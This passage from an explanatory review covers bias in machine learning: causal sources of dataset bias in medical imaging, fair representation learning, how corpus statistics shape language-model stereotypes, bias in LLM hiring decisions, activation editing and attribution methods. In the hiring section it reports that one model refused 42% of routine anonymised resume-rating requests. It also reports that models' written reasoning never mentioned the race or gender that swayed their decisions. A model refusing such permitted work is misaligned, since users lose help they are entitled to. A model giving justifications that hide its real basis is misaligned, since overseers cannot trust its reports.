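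A prevalence disparity is a difference between groups in how common a disease is (A → Z). The difference in Alzheimer's rates between age groups is a legitimate example. The disparity in the skin cancer example is unfair and arises through selection. A patient's race and disease can both affect whether they see a dermatologist, and the dataset includes only patients who did.

An annotation disparity is a difference in labelling between groups (A → Y). For example, if the software that labels chest X-rays from radiologists' reports handles English better than Spanish, hospitals whose radiologists write in Spanish will have more wrong labels. A network that recognises a hospital's scanner will then learn those errors along with the diagnoses. An annotation disparity can also be legitimate. Doctors diagnosing osteoporosis consider a patient's age when several conditions look alike on a CT scan,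 so two patients with the same scan may properly receive different labels if the hospitals using the model follow the same practice.

These problems can look alike in a model's results. Suppose a network finds 80% of the recorded pneumonia cases in men and 60% in women. If the women had their X-rays earlier, when the signs were fainter, the developers need images from comparable stages of the disease. If the network gives women lower scores because the data contain few women with pneumonia, the developers could give those cases more weight in training or adjust the cut-off. If the women's labels are often wrong, someone has to relabel the images.

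Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that neural networks reading chest X-rays were more likely to classify ill patients as healthy when the patients belonged to historically underserved groups, and concluded that the networks underdiagnosed these groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker reply in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the error rates alone don't support this conclusion. In one dataset, 7% of White women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40. With differences that large, using the same cut-off for everyone would produce unequal error rates even if all the labels were correct.

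Bernhardt and colleagues add that if doctors did underdiagnose some groups, the test labels would have the same fault as the training labels. Faulty test labels can hide a gap, as in the earlier hiring example, but they can also make a good model look unfair. Suppose each of two groups has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and the records wrongly list 25 of one group's ill patients as healthy. A perfect model would identify those 25 as ill. Measured against the records, its false alarm rate would be 20% for that group (25 of the 125 patients listed as healthy) and zero for the other group.

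### The "no fair lunch" argument

Jones and Glocker treat fairness as a problem of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Someone first decides which pathways in the causal diagram are unfair. The fairest model is then the one that would predict best on data without those pathways, even if no such data exist yet.

From this definition follows what they call the "no fair lunch" problem, after the "no free lunch" theorems about search and optimisation. The argument runs as follows:

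1. Which model is fairest depends on which pathways produced the data and which of them are unfair.
2. No model predicts best in every possible setting, so developers can't avoid the question by finding one that is always right.
3. Opposed causal accounts can fit the same training data equally well and favour different models.
4. Even a complete causal account leaves open which pathways are unfair, because that is an ethical question.
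5. Every measure of bias and every remedy therefore rests on causal and ethical assumptions, whether or not anyone states them.

Suppose a skin clinic's records contain 800 harmless and 200 cancerous lesions from group A, and 400 harmless and 200 cancerous lesions from group B. A new patient has a type of lesion that is twice as common among cancers as among harmless lesions. If the patient is in group A, the odds of cancer are 2 × 200 to 800, a 33% risk. If the patient is in group B, the odds are 2 × 200 to 400, a 50% risk.

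Lesions in group B may really be cancerous more often, in which case the model should use the group. Or the rate may be the same in both groups, but half the people in group B with harmless lesions never came to the clinic because it was expensive and the lesions didn't bother them. The records could be identical in both cases. If a free screening programme then brings everyone in, the correct risk for group B is 50% in the first case and 33% in the second. In the second case, a model that has learned 50% may send people for biopsies they don't need.

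Whether a model should use group information depends on how the model is used as well as on what causes the difference between groups. If the clinic stays expensive and the model serves only the people who come to it, 50% is the right figure for group B whichever explanation is correct. Someone might still object to the barriers that keep people away, but changing the prediction wouldn't remove those barriers.

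Choosing a measure of fairness involves similar assumptions. The equal opportunity gap compares a model's answers with the recorded labels, so it takes those labels as the standard. *No Fair Lunch* recommends such measures when all the pathways are fair. When some are unfair, it favours measures such as demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive answers at the same rate in every group, whatever the labels.

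*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that makes the best possible use of representative data may perform better for one group than another. Suppose risk depends on the features in the same way in two groups, but everyone in one group has a risk of 5% or 95%, while everyone in the other has a risk of 30% or 70%. The best model will be right 95% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second. Knowing a person's group wouldn't improve the predictions, because the features already contain everything relevant. Pfohl and colleagues suggest also comparing people with similar features, which would show that the model treats both groups alike.

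They also work out when a model that uses the group can still be trusted after being trained on a biased selection of cases. If selection depends only on the features, or only on the group, the best such model remains right for the whole population. If selection depends on both the group and the outcome, as in the skin clinic, the model may not.

### Objections and replies

Even if the argument is right, some causal accounts are better than others. Data can rule out some accounts, as the admission rates by department do at Berkeley, and so can knowledge of biology or of how a hospital works. *No Fair Lunch* accepts that statistical tests may be enough to identify the causal structure when only a few are plausible, but it claims that data alone can never identify it.

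A more practical worry is who decides which pathways are unfair. *No Fair Lunch* proposes asking whether the difference will persist in deployment, whether it has a known biological cause, and whether a medical ethicist would find it acceptable to use. The answers can conflict, since unequal access to doctors may well persist without being fair. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) notes that education can count as a legitimate qualification in one account and as a sign of accumulated disadvantage in another.

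Jones and colleagues reply that using any method means taking a position on this, so it is better to do so openly. Zanna and colleagues would go further by separating the ethical decision from the technical analysis and giving lawyers, auditors and the people affected a say in it. Neither proposal guarantees agreement, but if a hospital writes down "we assume that this difference in diagnosis is legitimate", its critics can dispute that specific assumption.

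It may also be impossible to know the right diagram. Zanna and colleagues ran three standard methods for inferring causal diagrams on Adult, the census data on income. One found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect ones, through variables such as marital status and working hours. Another found a direct path from sex but none from race. The third could establish only a path from marital status and left the rest unresolved. An analyst who had used only one method might have reported that race has no effect on income, when the method had only failed to find an effect in these variables.

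Zanna and colleagues still see some use for causal analysis, but they want analysts to disclose the assumptions that affect a result, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding, and match the strength of any action to the evidence and the stakes. If the possible harm is serious, an unresolved finding may be a reason for extra caution.

Developers can also calculate how far a fairness measure could move if the data had a given amount of bias, using a method from *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024). Even a few wrong labels can matter. Suppose a test set has 1,000 women, of whom 100 are labelled as ill, and a model finds 80 of those. The true positive rate appears to be 0.80. If another 20 women, 2% of the total, are ill but labelled as healthy, the real rate could be as low as 80/120 = 0.67 if the model missed them all, or as high as 100/120 = 0.83 if it found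 them all.

Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. All had at least one of three problems: labels that stand in for something else, cases missing because of how the data were selected, or outcomes affected by the decision-maker's other policies, as when a bank's interest rates influence who repays. Realistic amounts of bias could make a fairness measure almost uninformative. Demographic parity was the least affected, while measures of how often a model's positive predictions are correct were the most affected. This robustness doesn't make demographic parity the right goal, since a measure can be easy to estimate but irrelevant to the harm in question.

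Some critics think race and sex don't belong in causal diagrams. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a common objection is that nobody can change a person's race or sex in an experiment, so neither can be a cause. Defenders reply that people can still reason about such a change in theory. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a deeper objection by comparing sex to religion, which consists of beliefs and practices rather than causing them. A diagram with arrows from sex to career goals and to choice of department implies that sex would stay the same without those links.

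This objection is weak in the ultrasound and language examples, because the group is a place and a patient could have gone to a hospital elsewhere. It is harder to answer for race in the skin cancer example. One way to avoid it is to start the arrow from something more specific, such as the cost of a visit, which also makes clearer what would have to change.

### Removing group information

Fair representation learning, a popular remedy, is meant to remove any information that reveals a person's group from a network's internal features while keeping the rest. The usual method trains a second network to predict the group from those features and adjusts the main network until the second one can no longer do so.

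Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this can't both make a difference and be harmless if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The idea of the proof is simple:

1. Removal makes a difference only if ordinary training would have produced internal features that reveal the group. A well-trained network uses group features only if they help it predict the training labels better than the disease features alone would. The condition for an unbiased dataset must therefore fail in the training data.
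2. Removal is harmless only if what remains is as informative about the test labels as the whole image. What remains can depend only on the disease features, so the group features must add nothing. The condition must therefore hold in the test data.
3. If the two datasets have the same distribution, the condition can't fail in one and hold in the other.

The proof assumes that ordinary training ignores useless features. With too little data, training may not ignore them, and removing them might then help by keeping the network from learning noise. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

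When the test data do differ, removing group information may help, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. In the skin clinic's records, a model that uses only the lesion pools both groups and gives everyone cancer odds of 2 × 400 to 1,200, or a risk of 40%. For patients like those in the records, this is too high for group A and too low for group B. In the free screening programme, if the groups really have equal rates of cancer, the correct risk is 33% for everyone, so 40% is still too high. Counting each of group B's harmless lesions twice would give 33%. Trying to remove every trace of the group would also remove evidence of cancer, because cancer is more common in group B's records and a lesion that looks cancerous is therefore a clue to the group.

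Jones and colleagues tested removal on the same eleven combinations of medical images and patient groups as in the earlier mislabelling experiment. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three altered versions of each training set. In the first, they blurred half of the disadvantaged group's positive images to imitate a presentation disparity. In the second, they deleted half of that group's positive cases, and in the third, they labelled half of its positive cases negative. They compared ordinary training with two removal methods across 660 training runs and tested every network on unaltered data.

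When the training data were also unaltered, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven combinations, as the proof predicts. With altered training data, the result depended on subgroup separability. When separability was high, removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group, on average over the three kinds of bias, without harming the other group, but when it was low, removal made accuracy substantially worse for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that when a group is hard to recognise, its features are mixed with the signs of disease, so removing those features also damages the signs of disease.

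Removal helped most with the blurred images and little with deleted cases or wrong labels. This fits poorly with *No Fair Lunch*, which suggested that removal might suit prevalence disparities and doubted that anyone could fix unfair presentation disparities without better data. The newer evidence is more direct, but blurring is a crude imitation of a disease at a different stage. As in the mislabelling experiment, separability also varies with the type of image, which could explain part of the pattern.

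A better test would need biased training data and unbiased test data from the real world, but as Jones and colleagues point out, anyone who had the unbiased data could train on them instead.

Rebalancing the data has limits too. Developers sometimes resample a dataset until the group and the label are no longer linked. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that this isn't equivalent to deleting an arrow from the diagram. The balanced data can fail to fit the intended diagram, and balancing may interfere with other remedies that developers apply afterwards.

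Another approach is to direct a network towards the evidence it should use. In *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to focus on the parts of chest X-rays that radiologists had marked as relevant. They report narrower gaps between age groups and between the sexes in 27 of 30 comparisons, but their detailed results list only 24 gaps, of which 18 narrowed. Performance on X-rays from other sources also generally improved. When the researchers directed the networks to random parts of the image instead, the gap between the sexes also narrowed, but the networks became worse at diagnosis.

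## How do biases in text data reach a language model's answers?

A language model picks up stereotypes as it learns which words tend to appear together. It learns most of them early in training, and later training changes them little. But these stereotypes don't reliably predict the model's decisions. In hiring tests, adding a few details about the company can make a model favour some groups over others when it didn't before, and it often favours the groups that stereotypes put at a disadvantage.

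Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text, called a corpus, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Most of the text comes from web pages. The next token serves as the label, so nobody labels the text by hand, and a prejudiced sentence is a training example like any other. Some developers add a mid-training stage on a smaller amount of selected text. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on good example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

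### From word counts to a preference between sentences

A model that predicts tokens also gives a probability to any sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Two common tests for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, use these probabilities to compare pairs of sentences that differ in a few words. In one pair, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other describes it as full of diligent people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean that the model has no overall preference.

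The link to the corpus runs through word counts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words, u and v, appear near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is 0 if they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it goes up by 1 each time their frequency together doubles relative to chance. Suppose "lazy" and "diligent" are equally common in a corpus, but "lazy" appears near "Italy" 400 times and "diligent" only 100 times. The PMI of "Italy" with "lazy" is then higher by log₂(400/100) = 2. A model that has learned these frequencies will tend to assign a higher probability to a sentence about Italy when it contains "lazy" instead of "diligent".

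In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers publish the training text. They used a sample of the corpus to calculate the difference in PMI for each sentence pair, counting words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then compared this difference with the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no positive correlation. From training step 2,000 onwards, models consistently favoured the stereotype more in pairs where the corpus also favoured it more.

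### Stereotypes appear early and stay

Yahia and colleagues measured bias in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the bias scores rose most sharply in the first 6.82% of pretraining. Its general language ability also improved most then. The shared timing would make sense if both changes come from learning which words go together. The scores then stayed fairly stable through the rest of pretraining, mid-training and post-training, although some types of bias shifted slightly.

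CrowS-Pairs scores are easy to misread without the model's scores from before training. Before training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotype in 57% of the sentences about gender and 21% of those about religion. An untrained model can't know any stereotypes, so these preferences presumably come from accidental features of the sentences, such as their length. After 20,000 steps, the religion score had risen from 21% to 41%. Someone who saw only the 41% would think the model leaned against religious stereotypes, when it had moved towards them.

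To find out whether post-training changes how a model produces its preferences, Yahia and colleagues ran each sentence through the model three times. They began with a normal run. They then added random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one of the model's internal states from the normal run. The contribution of that state is

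(preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (normal preference − preference with noise)

If the preference is 0.10 normally, 0.02 with noise and 0.08 after restoring, the state recovers 0.06 of the lost 0.08, or 75%.

In three model families, the same internal states mattered before and after post-training. A state from either version worked about as well in the other version as that version's own state did. The strength of the preferences changed modestly and in no consistent direction. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

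Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to deal with bias during pretraining because post-training won't remove it. Their evidence supports this only for one kind of bias in fairly small models. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and the experiments on internal states used models of 1 to 1.5 billion. They also measured which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability to, while post-training is mainly meant to change how a model answers people. They tried a multiple-choice test, but the two smaller OLMo 2 models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, which can hide a bias.

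### What a corpus can and can't predict

A model's bias score is hard to predict from a description of its corpus. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size pretrained on different data, some of it from two large collections, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma1.7. The table shows how the StereoSet score changed with the mixture.

| Share from DCLM-Baseline | Share from Dolma1.7 | StereoSet score |
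|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 75% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 25% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 0% | 61.92% |

The mixture with 75% from DCLM-Baseline scored higher than either source alone. Filtering had inconsistent effects too. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points on another. The same filter raised the StereoSet score on both corpora.

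Some of these differences may be due to chance. Among ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation was 0.84 points on StereoSet and 1.21 on CrowS-Pairs. Each recipe had only one training run, so if the larger models vary as much, the seed could easily account for both the 1.57-point gap between the best-known source and the mixture and the 1.85-point drop after filtering.

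The seed mattered far more for individual types of bias. The ten models' scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points, which amounts to 14 pairs because CrowS-Pairs has only 72 on that subject. This variation between seeds is another case of the underspecification described earlier.

Deliberate changes to a corpus can have a clear effect on a model's bias. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) pretrained models on about 100 million words, a scale small enough to repeat the training many times. Male terms were twice as common as female ones in this corpus. For every sentence with a gendered term, the researchers added a copy with the gender swapped. This made the corpus 59% larger and clearly lowered the average score on two bias benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Adding the same number of random duplicates lowered it only a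 little, so most of the effect came from the balance between genders.

Trhlik and colleagues also removed every sentence that a classifier marked as toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the total. This reduced bias significantly, and by more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely helped surprisingly little, possibly because it introduced that model's own biases. They tested small models that fill in missing words, and they recommend checking any promising method on larger ones.

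Counting words can also mislead people about what a corpus contains. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at which words appear most often near names of groups in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. The words most typical of sentences with "arab" were mainly names such as "palestinian" and "lebanon", which reveal little about stereotypes. "White" often appeared with "racist", but a sentence can use both words to deny that all white people are racist. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to judge whether each sentence describes the group positively, negatively or neutrally.

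With this extra information, words like "terrorist" stood out in the negative sentences about Arabs, and "generosity" in the positive ones. Udagawa and colleagues then removed negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. The probability of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46% of its earlier value, while "generosity" became slightly more common. The researchers did not train a language model on the altered text, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

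### Does a bias survive fine-tuning?

Many developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. A carefully balanced dataset may not remove a bias that the model already has. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* by Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explains why with a linear classifier. A training step on an example with features x and label y changes the classifier's weights in proportion to

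(prediction − y) × x

If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate yellow squares with dogs. Fine-tuning it on a dataset with no yellow squares leaves the association unchanged, because the new data, though free of the bias, contain nothing that would correct it.

Salman and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks that classify images. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats using pictures where people always appeared with the dogs and never with the cats. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the network's answers still depended heavily on whether a person was present. In another experiment, they added a yellow square to some pictures of dogs during pretraining, then fine-tuned on data in which the square appeared equally often in every category. Fine-tuning the whole network removed the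 bias, but fine-tuning only the last layer did not fully remove it.

Research on an earlier generation of language models seems to point the other way. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, to predict people's occupations from their online biographies. Even with pronouns removed, the fine-tuned model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Weakening the links between pronouns and occupations in the pretrained model hardly changed this. A version with no pretraining showed much the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

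The fine-tuning data explained far more. A 10% increase in women's share of the biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the model's true positive rate for women relative to men.

The two results are probably consistent. The dog and cat pictures contained no people, so they could not correct what the network had learned about people. The biographies contain plenty of evidence about gender and occupation, so fine-tuning could replace much of what RoBERTa had learned before.

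Pretraining still mattered because it made the bias harder to remove. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation, the pretrained model's disparities barely changed. They point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change how the biographies describe men and women. Fine-tuning a model with an explicit objective to reduce bias may work better. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) did this, then replaced the model's last layer and fine-tuned it normally for another task, and some of the reduction in bias carried over.

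People now often adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias after Prompting* that findings about fine-tuning don't apply to prompting. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model linked "he" than "she" to a given occupation. They measured this difference in both the model's basic next-token predictions and its answers to a prompt. Across occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for every model.

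A high correlation means that the same occupations stay linked to the same gender, but the links can still weaken. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from about 22% to 10% when Sivakumar and colleagues prompted the model with a question. They also found that teaching models to follow instructions reduced the bias somewhat but left its pattern largely unchanged.

### Hiring decisions that change with the prompt

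Earlier studies of matching résumés had found that simply telling a model not to discriminate removed any gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short, artificial prompts, then made the prompts more realistic while keeping the instructions not to discriminate. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

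As described earlier, this produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For example, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from about 2% to 11%.

The effects of particular details were hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture and allowed only a yes or no answer, three leading commercial models of 2025 favoured Black candidates by 6% to 9%. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it was about as large after they deleted those phrases.

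The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Even Claude 4 Sonnet, whose developer had trained it to reason at length before answering, mentioned neither in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10% to 11% more often. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable for problems that a model can solve only by working through the steps. A model can accept or reject a résumé without such steps, and it can easily write a respectable justification for either answer.

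Removing names would not have been enough to prevent the bias. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models again favoured candidates whose résumés suggested they were Black. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, so this test alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

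### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. Their method assumes that race and gender each correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts about White people and on otherwise similar texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group at every layer. Do the same for men and women.
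2. Subtract one average from the other, scale each number by its usual variation, and shrink or stretch the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model processes a new text, move its activations, v, to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose the average position is 1 for texts about White people and 3 for texts about Black people, so the midpoint is 2. If a résumé is at 2.7, the edit subtracts 0.7 along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Afterwards every résumé is at 2, so the model can't use differences along this direction. The method does this for race and gender at every token and every layer.

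The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. The directions came from artificial texts that signalled race and gender through names and other explicit cues, but the edit also reduced the gaps between colleges. This strengthens the case that those gaps came from the models responding to race.

The edit lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler version, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings without a bias, the edit changed the share of candidates the models accepted by at most 1.8%.

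The method requires access to a model's internal activations, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. The test also can't show what happens when a sign of group membership carries relevant information. If a candidate has led a professional society for women engineers, for example, an employer may want the model to count the leadership and ignore the gender.

### Hiring tests outside the United States

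In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models in Japanese. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, put men's and women's names on them, and asked the models to rate them on behalf of two fictional Japanese companies. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference is small but could matter when many candidates have nearly equal scores. Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no significant difference.

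Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, but this was bound to happen because the paired résumés were otherwise identical. Real résumés contain many other clues. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study of Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names and made 4,000 versions with different languages, hobbies, school activities and volunteer work. The models could still infer both ethnicity and gender very accurately. Languages were the main clue to ethnicity, while activities and hobbies were more useful for gender.

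Each of the 18 models then chose between a résumé with these details and the same résumé without them. In another test, each model scored every résumé separately. The versions that suggested a Chinese man did best overall, and those that suggested Malay or Indian candidates generally did worst. In the separate scoring, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of the Japanese result. The gap between the best and worst groups was moderate, averaging 6.5 percentage points in the head-to-head choices. Asking for a short explanation widened the gap slightly on average, but the effect varied between models and was not statistically significant.

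Some of this may not be prejudice, because a robotics club could suggest useful skills and Mandarin could help in some jobs even if the advertisement didn't ask for it. However, the order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Tan and colleagues also deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés would probably give weaker signals.

The direction of a bias can also depend on the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job, and the models generally rated them as more qualified. Yet five of the seven models offered women less money on average, though the difference across all industries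 was less than 3 cents per dollar. The researchers asked each question separately, so the higher chance of getting the job can't explain the lower pay.

### Why stereotype scores and hiring decisions disagree

Stereotype scores tend to match the biases in the training text, while many hiring decisions go against them. These results are compatible because a stereotype score measures which sentence a model rates as more probable, which reflects how people write, while a hiring test measures how a sign of group membership changes the model's judgement of equally qualified applicants. A model may expect a nurse in a story to be a woman and still score a female applicant for a surgeon's job higher than an equally qualified man.

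A stereotype's influence also depends on how much other evidence the model has, and is greatest when nothing else in the text settles the answer. In the pronoun test, "he" or "she" could refer to either of two people in some sentences, while in others the grammar or meaning made it clear which one was meant. When Sivakumar and colleagues prompted Llama 3 70B with a question, its average gender difference was about 17% on the ambiguous sentences and 3% on the others. A résumé gives the model much more evidence, although this doesn't explain why the remaining bias should favour women.

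One popular explanation is that post-training overcorrects. People who rate a model's answers may reward it for avoiding prejudice against women and minorities, and the model may then favour these groups. Hoffstedde and colleagues found weaker effects in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B than in three commercial models, which they consider consistent with this idea. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that post-training is the cause. Gerszberg and colleagues also suspect overcorrection, which might explain why their models favoured women when asked directly about hiring but less reliably when asked about pay, where a bias may be less obvious.

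Overcorrection fits less well with the results from Singapore, where the models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. Overcorrection may depend on how the prompt signals the group, though nobody has tested this. A woman's name indicates her gender fairly directly, whereas mentions of baking or dance only suggest it, and post-training may have had less effect on how models respond to such hints.

The preference may also come partly from the corpus. Web text is not always more favourable to majority groups. In the sample of Common Crawl that Udagawa and colleagues analysed, more than 20% of the sentences about white people described them negatively, a larger share than for any other racial or ethnic group. Many of these sentences were about racism. A model could learn a negative association from them independently of post-training, though it is unclear whether this would affect how it judges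 a résumé.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the same hiring prompts to a model before and after post-training, and to copies post-trained on different data. If the preference for women and Black candidates appeared only after post-training and changed with the data, overcorrection would be the likely cause. None of these hiring studies made that comparison. It would also be difficult, because a model that has only been pretrained often fails to give a usable answer to a question.

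## What can explanation methods show about a bias the model has learned?

Explanation methods can point to the feature behind a bias, and they have exposed shortcuts that nobody suspected. But confirming that a model really depends on a feature requires changing the feature or the model and checking whether the output changes.

Explanation methods work from a model's inputs, outputs and internal numbers, rather than from a language model's written reasoning, which left out the effects of race and gender in the hiring tests. The methods suit different questions, and choosing the wrong method can make a biased model look fair.

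### Dividing an output among the features

Suppose a hiring model calculates

score = 0.8 × skill + 0.2 × university

where skill runs from 0 to 1, and university is 1 for graduates of University10 and 0 for everyone else. The firm invites applicants who score at least 0.7. Ana and Ben both have a skill of 0.75, but only Ana went to University10. She scores 0.80 and gets an interview. He scores 0.60 and doesn't.

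Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Gu and Oelke used on their hiring network, splits each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, give the condition that the features' scores R must meet for an output f(x):

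R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

In a model this simple, LRP multiplies each feature by its weight. It splits Ana's 0.80 into 0.60 for skill and 0.20 for university.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To calculate them for Ana, start from the average applicant and replace the average values with hers, one feature at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. Then average each feature's changes over every possible order. In a linear model the order makes no difference, and a feature's Shapley value is

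weight × (applicant's value − average value)

If the average skill is 0.5 and 10% of applicants went to University10, the average score is 0.42. Ana's score is 0.38 higher. Skill accounts for 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 of that difference, and university accounts for 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

| Applicant | Score | LRP, skill | LRP, university | Shapley, skill | Shapley, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
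| Ben | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

Both methods explain Ana's score correctly, although university seems a third as important as skill in one and almost as important as skill in the other. The results differ because LRP divides up her whole score, while Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and the average.

Ben's case is more worrying. He would have had an interview if he had gone to University10, yet both methods score his university at or near zero because, like most applicants, he didn't go there. An auditor who examined only the rejected applicants could easily conclude that university hardly mattered.

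The order of replacement matters when features work together. If a model accepts only people who know both Python and statistics, whichever skill comes second gets all the credit for an applicant who has both. Averaging over the two orders gives each skill half the credit. Twenty features have over a million combinations, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them.

### Testing for a named concept

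The features of an image are its pixels, so an attribution shows where the evidence lies but not what it is. If the area around a waterbird has a high score, the network could be responding to water, to the colour blue or to the line of the horizon. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which dates from 2018, tests one such idea at a time:

1. Collect pictures of the concept, such as water, and a set of random pictures.
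2. Run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to tell them apart by their activations at one layer. The direction that leads from the random pictures to the water pictures is the concept's vector, v.
3. For each picture of a waterbird, check whether moving its activations slightly along v raises the network's output for "waterbird".
4. Divide the number of pictures in which the output rises by the total number of waterbird pictures.

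If the output rises for 92 of 100 pictures, the score is 0.92. Researchers repeat the test with random pictures in place of the water pictures to see what score chance would produce. The score measures how often the output rises, so a concept that raises the output only slightly for every picture would score 1.

Concept methods also require someone to think of the concept first. Achara, Manickam and colleagues point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) that this makes the methods less useful for auditing a model whose shortcuts nobody knows.

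### The smallest change that flips a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received a different decision. For an input x, the method looks for the x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), provided that the model's decision on x′ is different

Ben would reach 0.7 if he had a degree from University10 or if he raised his skill from 0.75 to 0.875. Which change counts as "smaller" depends on how the developer weighs university against skill. If the method treats university as fixed, because people can't change where they studied, its explanation will include only the change in skill. That may be useful advice for Ben, but an auditor who reads it won't see the bias.

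An auditor who suspects a particular feature can change it and hold everything else fixed. The matched résumés described earlier work this way. They let an auditor measure the effect of a name or a college directly, without searching for the smallest change.

### Tracing an output to training examples

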